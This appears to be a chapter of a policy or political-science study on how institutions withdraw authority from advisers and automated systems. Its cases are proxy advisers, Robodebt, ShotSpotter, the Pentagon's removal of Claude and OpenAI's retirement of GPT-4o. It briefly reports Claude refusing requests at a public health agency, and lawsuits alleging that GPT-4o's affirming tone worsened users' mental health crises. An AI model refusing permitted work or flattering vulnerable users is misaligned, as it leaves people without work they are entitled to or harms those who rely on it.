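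Even so, the managers offered something that ISS never did, and the difference fits Coate and Morris's model. ISS earns money by telling people how to vote, and its staff, data and reputation are built around that work. BlackRock charges fees on the money it manages, and those fees are the same whoever votes the shares. ISS holds no votes and BlackRock holds many, but much less of BlackRock's income depends on deciding how they are cast. On Olson's argument alone, the three giant managers should have been the ones to fight, since each has a great deal of influence to lose and could easily afford the lawyers.

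Glass Lewis is a harder case. It went to court against the states alongside ISS, yet in October 2025 it said it would end its standard recommendations (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). From 2027, its clients will use their own policies or choose between several points of view. Glass Lewis is giving up the single recommendation that gave it so much influence, but it will still sell research and help clients apply their policies. It may have decided that giving every client the same recommendation had become a legal risk, and that it could stay in business without doing so. ISS is keeping its standard advice for investors who want it, but it now also sells research without recommendations.

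### JPMorgan replaces its advisers

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis for votes at American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI system it had built. Fortune (2026) called this the first such move by a major asset manager. The system collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Romanek in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. Wells Fargo has also stopped relying on the advisers' recommendations.

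JPMorgan needed nobody's permission to stop using the advisers. ISS could sue a state that tried to regulate its advice, but not a client that cancelled its subscription. Managers could therefore easily take back the authority they had handed to the advisers, at least if they could afford to do the work themselves. AI seems to have helped, since it can read thousands of company documents for less than a large staff of analysts would cost.

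AI was probably not the only reason for the change. The announcement came less than a month after the president's order, which had made it riskier to be seen following the advisers. JPMorgan had already decided to stop using their recommendations and rely on its own staff. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had called the advisers "incompetent", according to American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform*. He has his own interest in the matter, because ISS and Glass Lewis also advise shareholders on how to vote at JPMorgan.

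Smaller managers may not be able to follow because, as IR Impact points out, they can't spread the cost of their own research over trillions of dollars. If the largest clients leave, the advisers could end up with less influence overall but with customers who depend on them more. AI may change this too, once small managers can buy a system like JPMorgan's, though they would then have a new outside supplier in place of ISS.

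JPMorgan's portfolio managers still have the final say, but they could come to approve Proxy IQ's recommendations as automatically as other managers approved ISS's. Companies are already preparing for AI tools like this. In *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen (2026) advise them to consider how an AI model might read their explanations to shareholders.

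### Where the votes went

Savers have regained very little. Those whose money JPMorgan manages have no more say than before, because the decision moved from an outside adviser to the manager. Savers in BlackRock's and Vanguard's programmes can choose how their shares are voted, but only from policies that somebody else wrote. All the outside policies BlackRock offers come from ISS, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones. A client who no longer trusts BlackRock to vote can therefore give the decision to ISS, and the programmes may bring these advisers some of the influence they are losing elsewhere.

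Company boards may gain more than savers do. Voting as the board recommends was the most popular policy at Vanguard in 2026, and investors chose it for 38 per cent of the money, up from 24 per cent the year before. Exxon now lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with its board at every future meeting, though only one other company had copied the idea by June. These investors chose to support the board and can change their minds, but a proposal that the SEC published in September would reduce what shareholders can vote on. It would abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put many shareholder proposals on the ballot, leaving the matter to state law and each company's own rules, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

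## Automated decision systems that governments cancelled

Public agencies can often drop software on their own authority, as JPMorgan dropped its proxy advisers. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that governments or suppliers had paused, cancelled or banned. They define an automated decision system as a technical system that helps or replaces human decision-makers.

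### What 61 cancellations can show

The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and other websites, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 systems more closely and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, ten in the UK, 11 in the rest of Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Thirty-two were for policing and the law, 12 for welfare, mostly to detect benefit fraud, and five for child protection.

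Agencies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before cancelling them and had tested another nine. Three never got past development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that came before any known use. These were not reversals, because a city that bans facial recognition before its police use it has no contract to cancel and no officers who rely on it.

| Factor in the cancellation | Systems |
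|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147 because a cancellation could have several causes. The most common was the government's own doubt that the system worked. This is some evidence against the cui bono objection, since agencies had usually adopted these systems to save money or effort and still gave them up. But an agency facing criticism may find it easier to call a system ineffective than unfair. Outside pressure was also often needed. An official review or a legal challenge ended 18 of the 31 systems already in use.

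Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a crime-prediction program for four years, invited an independent review and decided not to keep the program. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, used a system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. It kept the system for two years despite known faults, while some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency stopped using it under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit, and in 2017 the state passed a law requiring that fraud assessments be made by people.

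Redden and colleagues' list of 61 cancelled systems shows that governments can take decisions back from software, but not how often they try and fail, because it leaves out systems that survived a campaign against them. The success rate would be 61 per cent if there had been 100 attempts, but about 6 per cent if there had been 1,000. Nobody knows the number of attempts, or even of systems, since few governments publish a register of the ones they use.

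### Campaigns that failed

*The Fall of an Algorithm*, a later study by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), includes some failures. It examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that governments and companies used or planned to use. In 24 cases the owner had abandoned the algorithm, and in 16 it was still in use. The 60 per cent who abandoned it can't be read as a success rate either, because the researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it.

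Most of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. Two weeks after a critical news story, it decided to stop. Other owners of algorithms denied the problem or tried to discredit their critics. In the United States, police unions and conservative groups spent money lobbying against bans on facial recognition. At least some of this organised defence came from the technology's users rather than its sellers.

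When an owner refused to give up an algorithm, removing it through the courts took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Replacing an algorithm could also be difficult. An organisation can easily turn off a chatbot that nothing else depends on, but when courts struck down algorithms that decided who qualified for care, officials had to rush to set up a new process and train people to run it.

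Vendors often had less to lose from a cancellation than one might expect. After a court ruled against Arkansas's use of a home-care algorithm, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, and the algorithm's developer paid nothing. A vendor that loses one city's contract can also keep selling to others. PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would happen, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police dropped its product, and it still had contracts elsewhere. SoundThinking, another police technology company, later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

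### Chicago's gunshot sensors

SoundThinking also makes ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire and then alerts the police. Chicago had spent about $49 million on it since 2018, according to OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024). ShotSpotter had less authority than an algorithm that sets benefit payments, because an alert could send officers to a street corner but they still had to judge what to do there.

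Brandon Johnson promised to end the ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor, and in February 2024 he announced that he would not renew it. SoundThinking disputed this at first. Days before the contract was due to expire, the city extended it so that the police could keep the alerts until late September. The extension covered the summer, when violence usually rises, and the Democratic National Convention (WBEZ, 2024). The police also needed time to reorganise the centres that used the alerts and to retrain staff. The city was asking for seven more months of service from a company it had just decided to drop, and the price was still under discussion, according to WTTW News' *Mayor Brandon Johnson Cancels ShotSpotter Contract, Fulfilling Major Campaign Promise* (2024).

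The two sides mostly relied on different kinds of evidence. Type Investigations (2024), working with a local newspaper, reported an analysis showing that ShotSpotter had routinely missed shootings in the areas it covered. Activists added that it brought more police into neighbourhoods without reducing violence. Supporters argued that quicker alerts helped officers respond and could save lives. Chicago elects a council of residents for each police district. The 8th District Police Council admitted in its *Public Comment on the Future of ShotSpotter* (2024) that the system was imperfect, but said that the city was short of officers and would need years to replace it with another acoustic system. The 12th Police District Council (2024) welcomed the cancellation.

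Both sides could be right, since a system that misses many shootings may still bring help sooner to victims of the ones it detects. Settling the question would require knowing whether more victims survived because of the alerts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that several gunshot victims had died in the weeks since the alerts stopped. But people also died of gunshot wounds while the sensors were working, so those deaths alone do not show that the shutdown caused additional deaths.

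On 18 September, four days before the shutdown, Chicago's city council voted 33–14 to let the police superintendent negotiate a new ShotSpotter contract. Fourteen of the 18 Black aldermen voted for it, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, said it was "gratified" by the support. Mayor Johnson called the measure illegal and vetoed it. An override would have needed 34 of the council's 50 votes, one more than the measure had received.

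Chicago police stopped receiving ShotSpotter alerts just after midnight on 22 September, and the company began taking down about 2,000 sensors. Some aldermen were still collecting signatures when the programme officially ended in November, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's ShotSpotter program officially expires* (2024).

ShotSpotter's defenders had a clear majority on the council and still lost. Dick Simpson, a political scientist and former alderman, told South Side Weekly that power over contracts had generally been left to the mayor. The contract's expiry date helped Mayor Johnson, because the defenders had to get something new passed while he only had to refuse. President Trump's veto had preserved the border emergency, whereas Johnson's completed a policy reversal. The power to block usually protects an existing arrangement, but it favors opponents when the arrangement lapses unless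 renewed.

The council's resistance is also hard to explain by financial gain. SoundThinking had a contract to protect, but the aldermen who voted for ShotSpotter said it kept residents of violent neighbourhoods safe. They were defending either a real benefit to these constituents or one they wrongly believed existed.

### How Robodebt worked

In Australia, the Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They checked the file, contacted the person and could ask the employer for details. From 2015 the department began to replace these checks with an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, meant to cover 866,857 past discrepancies. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, investigated the scheme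 after a change of government. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. But if someone did not explain a discrepancy online, the system spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work. In the other six months she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and the department demands that she repay money she was entitled to. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

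By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those the online scheme had dealt with. Many had never seen the first letter because it went to an old address. Others could not find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for only six months.

### Savings that left no room for officers

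The government adopted Robodebt in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, and they depended on keeping staff out of the process, because the scheme would have cost far more to run if officers had gone back to checking each case. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

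A legal warning therefore threatened the savings as well as the method. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. By early March, the cabinet proposal said no new law was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income as before.

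The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading Social Services about averaging. It cleared four other people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Officials seem to have believed that a proposal needing legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the government could not count on the Senate to pass it. The commission found no evidence that Morrison had asked them to avoid legislation.

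The commission's explanation of Withnell's conduct makes the savings seem less important as a personal motive. It blames his division's ignorance of the law, a rushed timetable and pressure from his superior to deliver the measure at the predicted cost. It also thinks he was exhausted and wanted a quieter life. The savings still mattered because they were part of what his superior wanted, but Withnell need not have cared about them himself.

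### Three more years of warnings

In September 2016 the department began sending out 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the newspapers were full of stories about false debts, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics, and officials found ways around one legal warning after another:

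- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave him new advice from one of its own lawyers that supported averaging as a last resort, but left out the 2014 advice. When he asked for earlier advice, officials supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading him.
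- Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those debts but neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with similar debts were unlikely to hear of them.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

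By then the forecast savings were out of reach. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and the debts were fewer and smaller than predicted. The government still defended the scheme until late 2019, perhaps more to avoid admitting the mistake than to save money. Each averaged debt the department collected added to what it might have to repay, and each public defence made stopping more embarrassing. Like the firm in Coate and Morris's model that has already invested, the government had more to defend once it had collected money unlawfully.

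People disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The next government, formed by the scheme's political opponents, said in its response to the inquiry that Robodebt was "not an innocent mistake". Justice Murphy, who heard a class action by people with averaged debts, found little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew it was unlawful. He cited the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He wrote this in 2021, before the royal commission uncovered much of the evidence about how officials had handled the legal warnings.

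Two people with averaged debts forced a change by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer. In September, he advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Renée Leon, then head of the department, testified that the minister, Stuart Robert, replied that "legal advice is just advice" and that the government would "double down". Robert denied dismissing the advice, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023).

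In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging and settled the second case, in which the court declared such debts invalid. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. The scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind down and left the government about A$565 million worse off, according to inquiry figures that a minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

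Australia's Robodebt scheme is better evidence of how a budget can give people a reason to defend a system than of authority shifting without a plan. Ministers planned the savings, and officials deliberately removed human checks to achieve them. The argument that those who gain from a shift will defend it is usually about people who have already gained something, but in 2015 the savings were only a forecast, and most were never achieved.

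### What the defenders stood to lose

SoundThinking stood to lose a contract worth roughly $8 million a year. The company said ShotSpotter was operating in more than 150 American cities, so it may have worried more that other cities would follow Chicago. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the company to fight, and it did support its allies on the council, though only the aldermen could vote.

Chicago's police stood to lose a tool and some routines, but not their jobs or their authority to respond to shootings. Once the alerts stopped, the department told residents that its commitment to public safety had not changed, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago mayor seeking alternatives as city's ShotSpotter contract expires*. The Australian departments had much more to lose. Ending Robodebt meant returning to expensive manual checks, giving up a promised saving, repaying the debts and explaining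 what had happened to the earlier legal advice. The departments resisted longer and by worse means, and no outside vendor urged them on, since Human Services had designed the scheme itself.

Finance officials have a different reason to defend a scheme, even one they do not run. If a government has already counted the scheme's savings in its budget, ending it leaves a gap that the government must fill with other cuts, taxes or borrowing. Australia's Department of Finance had approved Robodebt's costs, but according to the inquiry's overview, the cover-up took place in the two welfare departments. The finance officials may have believed the figures they received.

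The two cases also differed in who could end the system. In Chicago, it was a mayor who had promised voters he would. In Australia, ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time without a new law, but they had announced the savings and spent years defending the scheme. Nobody needed to lobby them to keep it, so the reversal had to come from people outside the government who could take the government to court.

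The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes to how savings proposals enter the budget. It said departments should attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law, record the assumptions behind the savings they forecast, and give the Department of Finance enough information to test them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government had put the rules on legal advice and recording assumptions into effect by February 2026. These checks come before the cabinet approves a saving, when officials can still drop a proposal without having to find the money elsewhere.

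## Two attempts to take an AI model away from people who relied on it

When Australia ended Robodebt, officers had to go back to checking people's income themselves. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's AI model Claude but moved the work to other AI models. OpenAI also struggled to withdraw GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It removed the model in August 2025, restored it within days and retired it in February 2026. People who relied on Claude or GPT-4o kept the model longer than planned and then lost it.

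### How Claude became part of classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. Until early 2026, though, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* adds that staff liked it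 because it was easy to use.

Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the defence technology company Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models to help identify possible military targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Some of Maven's *workflows*, or series of automated tasks, came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so removing Claude meant rebuilding parts of Maven, according to a Reuters report in Military Times.

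It is hard to say how much authority moved with this work. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. But a commander who reads a one-page brief sees only what a person or model selected for it. If analysts rarely check the selection, they have given up a good deal of judgement, much as the hospital's doctors did when they stopped reading files. Nobody can tell whether this happened without knowing how often analysts reject a model's output.

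### Why the defence secretary ordered it out

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two. These barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without further human involvement. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

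Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that he had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over his department. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

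Hegseth's principle that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a military fights is a good one, and Anthropic said it agreed. They disagreed over whether the two restrictions violated that principle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, the company would have had some say in an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, nor could it change the model or shut it down after delivery.

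Hegseth's order dealt with only one of the two possible shifts of authority. It removed a supplier that had set limits on what the military could do with its product, but did not address how much of the analysts' judgement had moved to AI.

### "Slow-rolling"

Some users were in no hurry to comply. In March a Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still creating workflows with it. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. But one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

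The information officer's plan comes closest to organised defence, because it depended on the order not lasting. The technologist's colleagues may only have wanted to finish what they were building. Reuters spoke to individuals, several of them anonymous, so its report cannot show how common such delays were. It describes no joint campaign.

Many of these people preferred Claude to the alternatives. One contractor called it "the best" and complained that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But six months later, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending his own policy, but the models had also changed by then, so he and the contractor could both have been right.

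Switching would have been hard even if every user had preferred ChatGPT. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. But developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and any new system had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

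### A deadline missed by five weeks

Hegseth's six-month period ended at the end of August. On 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal had taken 220 days, just over seven months.

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about what happened in between. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Multiple people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, for research and intelligence and in operations against Iran. Sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven and said analysts had used it there during the dispute. The BBC does not say when Claude was last used through Maven, so the accounts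 may conflict less than they seem. Palantir could have moved its main workflows early while some analysts kept using Claude for other tasks. But Michael had a reason to report quick progress, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so neither account is conclusive.

It is also unclear why the Pentagon missed the deadline. Kahn thought the delay showed how difficult it is to remove a model once other systems depend on it. Deliberate stalling may have added to the delay, and the military was also using the tool in a war while trying to remove it. The delay lasted about five weeks in total, and strong resistance should have made it longer.

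Removing Claude was also quicker than Saunders's estimate suggested. Alaska's lawyers had likewise expected a ban on plea bargaining to cause far more disruption than it did. Saunders may have been thinking of a new system rather than a new model in an old one, or the Pentagon may have hurried its reviews. The Pentagon also had contracts with three other AI companies before the dispute began. An agency without an approved alternative would probably have needed much more time.

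### What Anthropic was fighting for

Anthropic sued the government in March, but it did not try to make Claude hard to replace. During the negotiations, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The day before Hegseth's order, he publicly promised "a smooth transition to another provider", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports. In March he offered to provide the models and supporting engineers at nominal cost for as long as the transition took, according to The Washington Times (2026). By then Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help, so the earlier offers are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

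The company had a lot to lose beyond its Pentagon contract. Hegseth had also forbidden the military's contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results:

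- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in this case concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no such risk. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
- **Washington.** On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required any hostile intent. It was enough that Claude might refuse to work during an operation.

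The judges also weighed some of the same facts differently. Claude had refused some requests at a public health agency. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, while the D.C. Circuit treated the refusals as evidence of a risk. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

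As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions stands, according to MeriTalk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

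The lawsuits were organised defence, since a victory in Washington would have let Anthropic compete for Pentagon work again. They probably did little to delay Claude's removal. A temporary order from Lin in March may have encouraged users to expect Claude back. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during a war, and the removal continued.

Some of Anthropic's supporters had no obvious commercial reason to help it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, although their companies stood to win the work it was losing. Technology trade associations also filed a brief, but their motive was more familiar, because a government that can blacklist one supplier over its terms of use can do the same to others.

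### The work went to other models

The Pentagon replaced a vendor, but nobody proposed taking authority back from AI, which would have meant asking analysts to sort the images and write the briefs themselves. Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake had been to depend on a single model, and that it should use several. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI.

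In some offices, reliance on AI grew while Claude was being withdrawn. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another was paying for Claude at home, where work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes. The staff who searched data in Excel did briefly resume work that AI had been doing, but the official who described this thought it was wasteful.

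JPMorgan similarly replaced its proxy advisers with an AI system of its own. That returned no votes to savers, just as replacing Claude with ChatGPT returned no judgement to Pentagon analysts. The Pentagon's switch may even have weakened the analysts' control for a while. Kahn, who studies *automation bias*, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, worried that it would get worse early in the transition. People who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

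The Pentagon gained from using several suppliers because it can switch more quickly than it could in 2026 if one sets terms it dislikes. It is less clear how much freedom it gained from dropping Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

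Michael said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026). In a television interview on 20 November, he said the company was still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, although the Pentagon had said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

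### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

The dispute over GPT-4o was about reliance, not public authority. The model's users held no office, and OpenAI had always been free to change or withdraw it, so this was not a case of agentless drain. It still shows what a large, scattered group of beneficiaries did when a company took away an AI model and no orders or lawyers restrained them.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 451 days that GPT-4o had been the default. Some users complained that the change had broken their working routines, and others said they had lost a companion. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as admitting that it had been a mistake to remove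 models so suddenly when people depended on them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied how people protested, using every public English-language post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, except advertisements and duplicates. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts and marked which of ten themes each contained. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend or a source of comfort. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as using it every day in a creative business. About a third of the posts expressed at least one of these themes, and 6.3 per cent expressed both.

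These percentages are shares of posts, so they are weak evidence of how many users felt this way. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few busy accounts could have shifted the percentages a lot. Someone who was mildly annoyed, or happy with GPT-5, had little reason to use the hashtag. People also write dramatically when they want a company to notice.

Lai also looked at when protest turned into a demand for rights. Among the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. The share was about half in posts that described the change as forced, but there were only 31 of those. The pattern suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o made some of the anger worse, but it does not prove this, because people who were already angry may have been more likely to write about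 both force and rights.

The campaign continued after those first days. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used one of OpenAI's models to sort them. Many users argued that a newer model was no replacement if they could not continue what they had built up with the old one. They also objected to changes OpenAI made while GPT-4o was still available. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

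### The second withdrawal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creativity people had missed. More than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep it and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Gizmochina, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

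The figure of 0.1 per cent makes demand look smaller than it was. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 per cent could have been several hundred thousand people. The figure is also a share of all users, although only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), it would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. OpenAI also reduced the share by making another model the default for everyone. Even so, a company can reasonably stop maintaining a product that only 2 per cent of its paying customers choose.

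OpenAI may also have retired GPT-4o because of lawsuits. At least eight alleged that the model worsened users' mental health crises, partly because of the affirming tone that its defenders valued. The company did not give the lawsuits as a reason, but they made keeping the model riskier.

OpenAI did not at first retire GPT-4o from its service for software developers. It removed the latest version from that service on 17 February. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version it has kept there dates from November 2024.

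### Why both groups won time and then lost

Pentagon staff were under orders and could lose their jobs if they openly refused. But they had to do much of the work of removing Claude, so they could slow it down, and a supervisor would have struggled to tell reluctance from a real technical problem. ChatGPT's customers were free to protest and to leave, but they had no such control over the removal, because OpenAI could switch off a model without their help.

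The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between *exit*, leaving an organisation that has disappointed you, and *voice*, complaining in the hope of changing it. Lai found that #keep4o posts relied heavily on voice and seldom mentioned moving to another company's model, perhaps because many users thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Pentagon staff could not safely use either, so they complained anonymously and took their time.

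The customers kept GPT-4o for about six more months through voice, while the Pentagon removed Claude about five weeks late. This doesn't mean the customers had more power, because OpenAI chose to wait. It wanted to keep their goodwill and had no urgent reason to remove GPT-4o, whereas Hegseth had publicly declared his decision final. In terms of the earlier condition for reversal, V was much larger at the Pentagon, and the staff could add very little to D.

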